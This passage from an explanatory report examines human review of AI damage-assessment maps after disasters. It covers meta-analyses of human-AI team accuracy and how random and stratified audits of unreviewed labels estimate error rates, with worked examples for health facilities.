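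In Beirut and Mount Lebanon, the team also used records from the UN's security department and the Lebanese army, and checked results in the field, according to UNDP's *Building-Level Damage Assessment* (2026). This gave reviewers a chance to find errors that were invisible from above. Qehaja's *Better crisis data, faster recovery* reports that in Venezuela, the early satellite estimate of debris nearly doubled, to 2.1 million tonnes, after drone surveys, engineering inspections and field reports.

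An organisation can test whether its reviewers contribute information that the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* proposes pairing items whose model inputs are nearly identical and randomly swapping the reviewers' answers within each pair. If the reviewers rely only on those inputs, swapping their answers should make little difference to accuracy. If the original answers match the outcomes better than nearly all the swapped versions, the reviewers are probably using information that the inputs don't contain.

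The paper applied this test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with internal bleeding. It found strong evidence that the doctors used information missing from a standard risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate than their decisions. UNOSAT could run the same test on its analysts, but it would need ground inspections to establish which buildings were damaged.

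### Whether people and models do better together

The best-known evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' $g$, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.23$).

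The result depended heavily on who was stronger to begin with. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also tend to know when to overrule the AI. Across all the experiments, human-AI teams did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was the better of the two ($g = 0.46$), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). The analysis found an overall loss from teaming, but *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

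A larger analysis of generative AI has since found a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$). In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, teams did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.35$). The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so extraction errors may have affected the exact figures, but the overall pattern is more credible because it agrees with the earlier manual analysis.

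These results are a good reason not to have a person routinely approve every label from a model that is more accurate than they are. They are a weaker reason to skip review when the model lacks context, because neither analysis separates out experiments in which people had facts that the AI lacked. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

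The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work. This supports arrangements like UNOSAT's, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the studies with divided work may have differed in other ways. The experiments also don't measure coverage, which is UNOSAT's main gain. A map slightly less accurate than an analyst's may still be worth having for a district that no analyst would map in time.

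### Auditing what nobody reviews

The obvious objection to human review is the number of items. Spending 20 seconds on each of the 385,000 buildings in Jamaica would take about 2,100 hours, or a year of one analyst's working time. Referral rules reduce the load by sending only some items to analysts, but *To Defer or Not to Defer?* explains that some systems learn the right label only for the items they refer. Such a system could keep making the same confident error indefinitely without anyone noticing.

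Random audits address this without taking much time. Suppose a model keeps 100,000 buildings and an auditor checks 400 of them at random. If 20 labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. At 20 seconds per building, the audit takes little more than two hours. Even if 300 checked labels were all correct, an error rate of 1% would remain plausible, which would mean 1,000 mistakes among the 100,000 buildings.

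A random sample also contains few members of rare groups. If 1,000 of the 100,000 buildings are clinics, a sample of 400 will include about four, so the auditor should sample clinics separately. Suppose the labels are wrong for 12 of 400 other buildings (3%) and 60 of 200 clinics (30%). Pooling the two samples would give an error rate of 12%, because clinics are a third of the combined sample but only 1% of all buildings. Weighting each group by its true share gives an overall error rate of about 3.3%.

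The concern is realistic. Robinson and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of how well their laboratory's damage map classified health facilities in Turkey after the 2023 earthquakes. The map correctly labeled 94% of the undamaged facilities but found only 43% of the damaged ones, partly because it left out rubble outside a building's outline. An audit of all buildings together might not have revealed how often the map missed damaged health facilities, which rescuers particularly needed to find.

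Auditors also need better evidence than the model had, at least for part of the sample. In Myanmar, for example, UNOSAT's users uploaded more than 1,000 photographs from the ground. But field workers took them at clusters of reported damage, so the photographs were more useful for catching false alarms than for finding damage missing from the map. Visiting a few randomly chosen buildings marked "no visible damage" would help auditors find that missing damage.
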